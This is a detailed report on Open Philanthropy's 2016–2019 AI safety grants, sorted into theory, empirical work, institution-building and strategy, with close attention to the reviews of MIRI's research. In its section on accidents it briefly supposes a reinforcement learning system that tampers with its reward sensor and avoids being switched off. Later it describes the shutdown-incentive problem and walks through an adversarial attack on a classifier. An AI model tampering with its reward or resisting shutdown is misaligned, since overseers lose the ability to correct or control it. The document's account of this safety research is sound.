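# Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants of 2016–2019, sorted by type of research

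## Open Philanthropy and how its AI grants can be sorted

Open Philanthropy was an American organisation that researched charitable causes and recommended grants, for most of its history mainly to one foundation, Good Ventures. The money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Between 2016 and 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended about 35 grants to reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence. They totalled roughly $117 million, most of it in two grants, one to the AI developer OpenAI and one to a policy centre at Georgetown University. The rest paid for mathematics, machine learning experiments, doctoral students, forecasting and other work. Sorting the grants shows what kind of work the funder favoured, though the answer depends partly on how they are sorted.

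GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures started the organisation together as GiveWell Labs. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017, partway through the period of these grants. Alongside its figures for 2023, Good Ventures still reported that it employed no full-time staff and relied on recommendations from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the arrangement as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The intentions behind the grants are therefore mostly those of Open Philanthropy's staff.

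On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, mainly because it no longer worked for just one donor. It had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, but Coefficient Giving (2025) also reported directing over $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 up to the announcement. Two smaller reasons were that outsiders kept confusing it with better-known organisations, and that many staff felt "Open" fitted less well than it had in 2014, when they published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. This report uses the old name because all the AI grants of 2016 to 2019 were made under it.

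### How a grant came about

Open Philanthropy chose causes before it chose grants. It compared many problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and picked some as "focus areas", including "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". It tried to have at least one staff member who knew each area well. Helen Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes how grants were then made. A "grant investigator", usually the programme officer for the area, heard of a group that needed money and asked it some basic questions, such as what the money would mostly pay for and who else might provide it. The investigator needed approval from senior staff before telling the group that Open Philanthropy had a "strong interest". The investigator and the group then settled the details, and senior staff made the final decision.

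Legally, that decision produced only a recommendation. From mid-2015 most of the money came from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose host organisation has final legal authority over grants, which is why the grant pages describe Open Philanthropy as "recommending" a sum. The distinction hardly matters in practice, since more than 99.5% of the grants that staff conditionally approved have gone on to receive funding, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*.

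By March 2017 Open Philanthropy had adopted what it called the 50/40/10 rule. Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% needed only some basic checks. A small AI grant may therefore reflect what one officer thought worth trying. Larger grants got more investigation, so they are better evidence of what the organisation as a whole wanted.

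Toner also said that staff particularly liked funding impressive people or groups who had a reasonable idea and too little money. If the group was strong enough, staff did not worry much about the idea, and took it mostly as a sign that the group could use more funding. This makes it harder to infer priorities from research topics, since a grant for a project on robust image recognition could have been made mainly because staff were impressed by the professor.

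### Transformative AI and AI safety

The focus area was mostly about systems that did not yet exist. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave Open Philanthropy's name for them, "transformative AI". Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since "comparable" leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed test that a system could pass in any of three ways:

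- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It could be the core of a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

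The term "transformative AI" is broader than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence" because it doesn't require a machine that matches people at everything. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

In these grants, AI safety means work to reduce the chance that such systems cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, separated misuse from accidents. Misuse means that someone such as a dictator or a terrorist gets hold of a very powerful technology that AI has made possible. Accidents come from systems that pursue the goal their programmers wrote down instead of the one they meant, or that fail to detect when their circumstances have changed. His example was a reinforcement learning system, which learns to maximise a numerical reward. If it plays a video game, it can only raise its score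 by playing well. A much more capable system acting outside a game might find that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid being switched off, which would formally solve the problem in a way nobody wants. Karnofsky also mentioned job losses and inequality, but thought Open Philanthropy would probably focus on them less, because he expected them to develop gradually and to be less extreme and somewhat less neglected.

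### Four categories and two rules

Open Philanthropy had a rough division of its own. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early overview of the cause, has a short list of things a philanthropist could fund: technical research, research in law, ethics, economics and policy, and education related to such research. For the grants of 2016 to 2019 this is too coarse on the technical side. A mathematician who proves theorems about idealised reasoners and a student who trains neural networks may share a worry about accidents, but they do very different work. Splitting technical research in two gives four categories:

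- Theoretical research is mathematical or conceptual work on AI safety that does not train or test learning systems.
- Empirical research trains, attacks or measures learning systems, or runs experiments with people.
- Institution-building means founding or running a centre, supporting its operations, or training and recruiting researchers.
- Strategy is work on policy, governance, forecasting and the behaviour of governments and companies.

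A grant can reasonably be sorted by activity, meaning what the people it pays do, or by purpose, meaning what Open Philanthropy said it hoped to gain. Sorting by activity is the main rule.

Suppose Open Philanthropy gives a university laboratory $400,000 to pay two doctoral students to train image classifiers and then try to fool them. On the grant page, it explains that it hopes the award will draw more computer science departments into safety research. The grant is empirical research if sorted by activity, since the students run experiments, but institution-building if sorted by purpose, since the hoped-for gain is "field-building", Open Philanthropy's term for increasing the number and quality of people working on a problem. Neither classification is mistaken, so the choice of sorting method determines which category's total includes the $400,000.

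Even when sorted by activity, some grants are mixed. Suppose the laboratory also spends part of the money on a yearly workshop. The whole grant is counted under the first use that Open Philanthropy lists on the grant page. If the listed use is "research on image classifiers and an annual workshop", all $400,000 counts as empirical research. This is crude, but the pages seldom break a sum down, and guessing the shares would be worse. General support, which a grantee may spend on any of its work, is harder to sort because the page may not list a use. In that case, the grant has to be sorted by what the grantee's staff mainly do.

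Sorting the grants by purpose would help show what the funder wanted, but the evidence of purpose is limited. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (September 2016), Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. He gave AI as an example of why. Two blog posts on the case for working on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours, and they still gave only a broad outline of reasons that came from many private conversations. He also said that staff writing about AI risked looking alarmist to some readers and overconfident about technology to others, so they took care over what they published.

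The investigator who argued for a grant usually did not write the public explanation of it. Under the standard procedure described in Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, communications staff drafted the text, the investigator approved it, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. A grant's stated purpose is therefore a short, careful summary by someone else. The main argument for sorting grants by activity is that the work a grantee's staff do is easier to check.

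### The record and its limits

The record consists of the roughly 35 grants dated 2016 to 2019 that Open Philanthropy filed under its AI focus area. Staff normally published a grant's date, amount and recipient, with a link to the focus area, even when they wrote no detailed account of it. Good Ventures also generally listed the grants it funded in its own database, which allows some cross-checking. Since the renaming, there is no longer a central database. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes one database for each fund, with the old summary pages still available for most grants from 2012 to mid-2025.

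The amounts are commitments, often for several years, and are dated by when they were awarded. In 2018, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded five-year fellowships to seven doctoral students. The record lists the whole sum under May 2018, although much of the spending came after 2019. Yearly totals therefore show when Open Philanthropy made its choices, but are a poor measure of how much safety research took place in a given year.

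Amounts can also change after the award. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists $1,135,000 for those seven students, while Open Philanthropy lists $1,245,000, a difference of $110,000, or nearly 10%. Open Philanthropy explained that its figure was an estimate because future tuition fees and exchange rates were uncertain. Differences of this size have little effect on the overall split, but they are a reason to distrust any total given to the nearest thousand dollars.

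Open Philanthropy published almost all of its grants, but withheld a few to protect safety or privacy, or because publicity would have helped a grantee's opponents. It only sometimes published contracts for "grant-like" work, such as research on a priority topic. The number of unpublished grants and contracts that concerned AI is unknown.

A more visible gap in the AI record comes from how Open Philanthropy labelled its grants. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a research and outreach organisation concerned with global catastrophes, received general support every year from 2016 to 2019, starting with a $100,000 award that Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support* dates to March 2016. The four awards total $550,000. Open Philanthropy filed all of them under "Global Catastrophic Risks", so they fall outside the AI record. Yet it wrote that it expected FLI to use one of the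 $100,000 awards primarily to organise a call for proposals in technical AI safety research, which makes that award an AI safety grant by any ordinary standard. The sum is tiny next to $117 million, but it shows that the focus area is an administrative category that leaves out some funding for the same cause.

### The 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute

The 2016–2019 range leaves out one important early grant, also to FLI. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* lists it as $1,186,000, awarded in August 2015. In January of that year, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, after which Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million, and nearly 300 teams applied.

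Open Philanthropy's programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of the machine learning researchers who advised the organisation, and they concluded that $6 million would leave some promising proposals unfunded. Around May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Its staff then attended the panel meeting in late June and set the final amount so that every proposal the panel had judged strongest could go ahead. The extra money also solved a problem created by Musk's requirement that FLI spend $2 million of his donation a year for three years. Under that rule, any project that lasted only one or two years would have left part of the budget unusable.

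FLI funded 37 projects, which would have been hard to sort. One, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was about keeping the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values. Others tried to have AI systems learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. FLI also funded a study of AI's economic effects, another of human control over weapons, and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy. Sorting by activity scatters these over most of the four categories. The tie-break does not help much, since the stated use is simply "research proposals". Sorting by purpose is not clean either, because Open Philanthropy valued both the research and the benefit to a young field of having its first formal call for proposals go well. It worried in particular that rejection by FLI might put good academics off the subject.

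Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result but had some complaints. FLI had advised finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, possibly for that reason. Deep learning, already one of the most active parts of AI research, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Daniel Dewey, who had worked closely with FLI to run the call, later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risks.

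## Theoretical research: the grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, received the most money for theory in the record. Open Philanthropy gave it three general support grants in the period: $500,000 in 2016, $3,750,000 in October 2017 and $2,652,500 in 2019. These total $6,902,500, about 6% of the $117 million. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI grew quickly, although it had doubts about the research throughout.

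MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, it spent several years mainly writing about the problems of AI safety, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research.

### What MIRI worked on in 2016

MIRI called its main research programme Agent Foundations. Much of it was "highly reliable agent design", the study of how an ideal system should reason and make decisions, initially setting aside how much computing power it would need. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives the goal as learning how to design systems that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned.

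One topic was logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about things that logic already settles. For example, nobody has computed the digit of π in position 10^100, so the sensible probability that it is a 5 seems to be about 1/10. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. The digit's value follows from the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of π, so anyone who is certain of those has to give "it is a 5" a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The theory assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of its beliefs, which no real computer can do.

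Another topic was reflective reasoning, in which a system reasons about systems like itself. For example, a program that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe might have to decide whether to switch on an exact copy of itself. The copy will also act only on proofs, so the original needs to show that whatever the copy proves is true. But both use the same logic, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The program therefore cannot prove in general that its copy is trustworthy.

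Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI used formal logic because it was the best tool mathematics had for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", not because MIRI expected real AI systems to run on it. He expected any advanced system to face conclusions that it had no time to work out, and he doubted that people could make such a system safe without a principled theory of how it reasoned.

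In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, on advanced systems that resemble the machine learning of the day. Half of its team planned to spend most of the next year on eight problems, and the work was to be mostly theoretical. In one problem, a classifier was trained on tanks only on cloudy days and scenes without tanks only on sunny days, and researchers want it to detect that a tank in sunshine is ambiguous and ask a person. In another, a system that has analysed 100 burritos should make more of them without drifting towards odd cases, such as tiny burritos, which are cheaper to make. A third problem was how to build a system with no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown.

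### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy found this research unusually hard to judge. MIRI worked outside academia, and its questions often fell between subfields, so few people were clearly qualified to assess it. Nick Beckstead, the programme officer for scientific research, led an investigation with Daniel Dewey. They asked MIRI for its best work from the previous 18 months, with some preference for work by newer staff, because they wanted to know what one more researcher would add. MIRI sent four papers and one result it had not yet written up.

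Two of four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each paper in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It published reviews of three of the papers as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The unwritten result got no outside review, partly because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The staff and the advisors then met for a full day to discuss their findings.

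Before the reviews went out, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. The table compares Soares's forecasts with what the external reviewers thought.

| Paper or result | Topic | Forecast: bad / meh / good | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Reflective reasoning | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Logical uncertainty | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
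| "Inductive Coherence" | Logical uncertainty | 20% / 60% / 20% | Unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Logical uncertainty | 35% / 57% / 8% | Unimpressed; one reviewer found gaps in the proofs |
| Logical induction (unwritten) | Logical uncertainty | None | No external review |

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research the funder might support. It held the second view much more tentatively, because some advisors thought versions of the research could be quite valuable if done well.

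Still, the advisors generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning (training large neural networks). Karnofsky took seriously the possibility of transformative AI that soon, so the focus area existed partly to prepare for this case.

Most reviewers found the progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison is unflattering for an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015, but it covers only the five items, and the selection favoured newer staff.

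One advisor's comments on "Inductive Coherence" illustrate what the advisors wanted instead. Q-learning, a popular method for training systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers had found a correction, double Q-learning, and shown that it improved the performance of modern systems. The advisor wrote that good research in the area looked like this by default. "Inductive Coherence" was about what a reasoner would conclude given unlimited time, while the advisor wanted to know whether a particular system behaved sensibly now.

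Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but thought that the machine learning community would do it anyway. He traced most of the disagreement to two differences. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about aligning a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first.

#### What the forecasts were worth

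MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in advance that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made real progress. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence, because reviewers would have responded in much the same way to good and bad work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, went further in comments he wrote before the reviews, saying he expected useful safety techniques to have very simple cores that outsiders would think they could have come up with themselves. He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a problem.

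This defence leaves a funder with hardly any way to tell good theory from bad. Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative to the review, beyond the long conversations it was already having. Soares's forecasts of the reviews were also imperfect. He gave the reflection paper only a 10% chance of a good external review, but its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. He also expected nobody to find serious technical flaws, but a reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" wrote that the validity of the results could not be established from the proofs as they stood, though the reviewer suspected they could be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

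### Why $500,000

The alternative was about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy turned this down mainly because of its doubts about Agent Foundations. It also objected that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and very little hands-on experience with machine learning, and it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

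Open Philanthropy funded MIRI despite its doubts about the research, partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment. MIRI had worked on AI safety for many years when few others did. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about its research. If the work turned out to be better than it looked, a grant would matter a lot, because traditional funders were unlikely to fund it.

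Open Philanthropy's remaining reasons for the award had much less to do with the theorems. It thought that supporting MIRI would add thoughtful people to the field without drawing them away from places where they would do more good. It liked having an unusually pessimistic group that looked for ways standard approaches could fail. It gave MIRI credit for writing in depth, as early as 2001, about the value alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system the goals its makers intend. MIRI had also helped to start other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Part of the award repaid senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

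Someone who sorts by purpose could reasonably call this award institution-building. Sorted by activity it is theory, since that is what MIRI's researchers did.

Open Philanthropy said that it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 as the best signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet its full needs. The sum was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget of roughly $2 million, and similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to offer its stronger academic grantees, though not the very strongest. It explained that the comparison with academic grantees covered everything MIRI did, and that it did not rate MIRI's research alone that highly.

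MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. It also said that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to a more significant result, logical induction. Logical induction was the result that had not yet been written up and that no outside reviewer had seen.

### Dewey's post and the replies

Open Philanthropy had promised to write more about its technical reasons, and Dewey did so on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2017. Both Open Philanthropy and MIRI had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The post gave Dewey's own views, and he warned that some colleagues and advisors disagreed with parts of it.

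Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, began with the best case he could make for the research. The argument is that advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and that people may be unable to intervene once a system becomes capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason, its designers will probably make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic. They should therefore understand what they are doing before they build it. Dewey compared seeking this understanding to basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

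Dewey accepted much of this, including the claim that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but he doubted whether MIRI's kind of theory would ever apply to a real machine. The obvious precedent was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that needs unlimited computing power. Dewey could find no case of anyone using a complete description of that sort to predict or fix a problem in a working AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

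Dewey also thought that a very promising approach would have won more support from AI researchers. The best objection he knew of was that AI researchers might be overlooking MIRI, as philosophers seemed to be. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He didn't find the objection convincing, because he had spoken to a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory work, and he knew of no similar support for the research on agent design.

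Given these two doubts, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He then cut the estimate to about 10% because he thought another approach looked better, in which researchers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with them when it is unsure. This approach fitted existing machine learning, and Dewey thought that if it worked, MIRI's theory would add little.

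One reader replied that if he believed the research had a 10% chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe, he would want as many people as were available to work on it. Dewey, though, expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at the time to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. MIRI's theory attracted few AI researchers, so it was poor value by that standard. In its favour, other funders were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could use the money at once. Dewey wanted enough of this research to continue that people could find out if he was wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

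Soares replied that a better understanding of how a system reasons should help with many kinds of failure, and that MIRI did not expect each piece of theory to prevent one particular disaster. He compared early design mistakes to a small decision made in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later.

Another commenter objected that Christiano's version of learning from people looked more promising only because fewer critics had examined it. Christiano partly agreed, but replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code, and that MIRI's approach would have many of the same problems. The same commenter complained that all four advisors in the 2016 review either came from machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and so might share a blind spot.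 The criticism is fair, although another participant pointed out that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and moved away from it.

Some readers wanted MIRI's theories tested, and Dewey suggested a test involving AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players at Go. AlphaGo has to estimate the result of a search through possible moves that is too large to finish. This is a form of logical uncertainty, so a good theory of logical uncertainty might help explain how such programs go wrong.

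In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still described the approach as one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety. In the comments on Richard Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective on AI alignment, Wei Dai argued that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for a small team's attempt to build a self-improving AI. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had that plan in 2016, and added that a plan that began with solving agent foundations would at least have failed gracefully. An early contributor to the field wrote in the same thread that agent foundations was enjoyable mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems people are now developing.

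### Logical induction and the $3,750,000 of 2017

A few months after Dewey's post, Open Philanthropy greatly increased its support, mainly because of a review of logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI had by then written up.

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market with a share for every statement. A share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true, and its price on any day, between $0 and $1, is the statement's probability that day. Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 5" at $0.30, for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell that share every time, collecting $0.30 and paying out $1 in about one case in ten, for an average profit of $0.20 a share, and could do so forever. The prices are a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently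 computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can set such prices. It is far too slow for practical use, but over time its probabilities come to fit both logic and statistical patterns. The two papers that the reviewers disliked had each achieved half of this. Soares explained that "Inductive Coherence" dealt with logical relations, ensuring that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never added up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" dealt with patterns such as the frequencies of the digits of π. The simple methods for these two tasks conflicted, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

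Open Philanthropy said that it had received a "very positive" review of this work from an unnamed machine learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors also considered the reviewer's own research outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Dewey had counted the lack of similar support against the research.

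This was still only one opinion, and Open Philanthropy said that it would not generally give any lab a comparable grant on that basis alone. On balance, its advisors' views left it sceptical. But it had become more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other safety work. It was also less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement, as it might have in 2016, when Open Philanthropy had made few AI grants. By late 2017 it had made several more.

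The award was $3,750,000 over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had rejected about 14 months earlier. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had become more confident that theoretical research was worth funding even though it was unlikely to succeed, but nobody there had concluded that theory was the best route to safe AI.

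### The 2019 grant and the committee that set it

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant, which it topped up that November to a total of $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) that its view of the pros and cons had not changed much. A new body, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, had set the amount.

The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read and discussed material from several large grantees in the effective altruism community, then each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Each grantee received the average of the votes. For example, if three members voted to give a group $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, it would receive $3 million.

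Open Philanthropy set up the committee because it had found it hard to choose grant sizes for these organisations and felt that it wasn't overseeing them closely enough. It added that individual donors sometimes seemed to overestimate how deeply it had investigated the organisations. It ended the committee in February 2022.

This makes the 2019 figure poor evidence about research priorities. The members were comparing MIRI with other organisations in the effective altruism community, some of which may have done no technical research, so a vote for MIRI didn't imply a preference for theory over experiments. The $500,000 grant in 2016, by contrast, came from people who had spent months arguing about the research itself.

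The committee also set the size of the next grant, $7,703,750 over two years, which Open Philanthropy awarded in February 2020, just after the period this report covers. It was larger than the three earlier grants combined. About $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) estimated that the grant and the money still due from 2019 would together cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

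### How much of the money paid for theory

All three grants were general support, so whether they count as "theoretical" depends on what MIRI's staff mainly did. The label fits the 2016 grant well. MIRI said it would use the $500,000 to study the questions in both of its agendas, and the machine learning agenda was also largely theoretical. Little came of that agenda in any case, because its problems proved very hard and the researcher in charge spent much of the time on other work, including logical induction.

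The 2017 grant is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy expected it to pay mostly for salaries, including those of research engineers. That December, MIRI (2017) announced that it would put more effort into experiments and into trying out ideas in code, while continuing with Agent Foundations. It had hired its first engineers for this work and hoped to add about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. Looking back on 2017, MIRI described new projects with "a much greater reliance on hands-on programming".

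MIRI hired more slowly than planned. It had added three research staff by the time of its review of 2018, and thought six to eight hires by the end of 2019 more likely than ten. Its spending still grew from $2.1 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2018, and MIRI (2018) expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. Without the 2019 award, the $1.25 million a year from the 2017 grant would have covered only about a quarter of that, well short of the half Open Philanthropy had aimed for.

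Programming counts as empirical research here only if it involves training or testing a learning system, which writing software for checking proofs does not. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares described the purpose of the new work as "deconfusion", roughly learning to think clearly about a subject on which people's ideas are still muddled. That sounds closer to theory, but outsiders had little chance to check. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI had decided to keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them.

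MIRI planned to use the 2019 grant for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Research comes first in that list, so under the main rule the whole grant counts as theory, although some of the money clearly went to training people. A separate $150,000 grant for a retraining programme, and grants for the forecasting project AI Impacts that passed through MIRI, belong in other categories.

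These awards therefore contributed at most their full $6.9 million to theory. If half of the 2017 and 2019 money paid for engineering experiments, training and support staff, the figure would be about $3.7 million. The true share is unknown, but Agent Foundations remained active throughout, and MIRI published too little about the newer work to justify assigning any particular part of the money to another category.

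## Empirical research: the grants to university machine learning labs and Ought

Between 2017 and 2019, Open Philanthropy gave about $7.6 million to machine learning labs at Stanford, at Berkeley and in Montreal, and about $1.5 million to Ought, a new nonprofit. Together, these grants come to $9.1 million, which is roughly 8% of the $117 million and about a third more than MIRI received. Sorted by activity, all of it counts as empirical research. These figures exclude the grants to OpenAI and to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a new centre at Berkeley.

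| Lead researchers | Amount | Length | Stated topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $25,000, then $1,337,600 | Four years | Adversarial attacks, verification, systems that know when they are unsure, goals given in natural language |
| Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, Montreal | $2,400,000 | Four years | Left open |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | Four years | Badly specified objectives in robots |
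| Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | $1,145,000 | Three years | Generative models for robustness and interpretability |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 | Three years | Robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences |
| Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, Stanford | $100,000 | Not stated | Machine learning security |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought (2018) | $525,000 | One to three years | Deliberation and amplification |
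| Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought (2019) | $1,000,000 | Two years | Factored cognition |

### Reward learning and reliability

Most of this research aimed at what Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, called reward learning or reliability. He gave both as priorities for getting AI systems to do what their operators intend.

The easiest goals to give a machine are ones it can measure, such as the balance of a bank account, but most of what people care about is harder to measure. Researchers in reward learning therefore want a system to learn its task by interacting with people, and to act cautiously when it is unsure what they want and a mistake would be serious. Levine and Dragan's robot project is in this area, as is Liang's interest in letting people explain goals in ordinary language.

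Training can cover only a small part of the situations a system will later face, and reliability means that it won't behave very differently in the others. Its designers need to know that it won't. Abbeel and Tamar planned to work on this with generative models, which learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. Open Philanthropy expected their grant to pay for doctoral students and summer undergraduates. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* dates the grant to November 2018. Steinhardt's grant covered both aims.

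Dewey illustrated the reliability problem with an adversarial input, a picture of a panda that someone had altered to make an AI system misclassify it. To see how this works, suppose a simple classifier has to decide whether a greyish image, 28 pixels by 28, shows a 3 or an 8. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means 3 and a negative total means 8. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and a certain picture of a 3 gets a total of 2.

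An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Changing all 784 pixels lowers it by 3.92, to −1.92, so the classifier classifies the image as an 8. A person would still see a slightly grainy 3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.14, which is why ordinary testing can miss the weakness.

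Neural networks are more complicated, but the same kind of attack works on them. Dewey said that this fragility was only part of the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. It was a useful part to study, though, because researchers could test it on existing systems.

### Planning grants and personal contact

Open Philanthropy's staff found these labs by talking to professors individually rather than advertising for proposals, and in some cases paid the professors for the time the talks took. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*, the $25,000 Liang received in March 2017 was to let him spend significant time on the process of deciding whether his group should get a much larger grant. He described the problems he wanted to study, why they mattered and how he might make progress, and two technical advisors reviewed what he wrote. Both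 recommended the larger grant, although they disagreed with Liang and with each other about parts of the plan. Open Philanthropy awarded the $1,337,600 in May.

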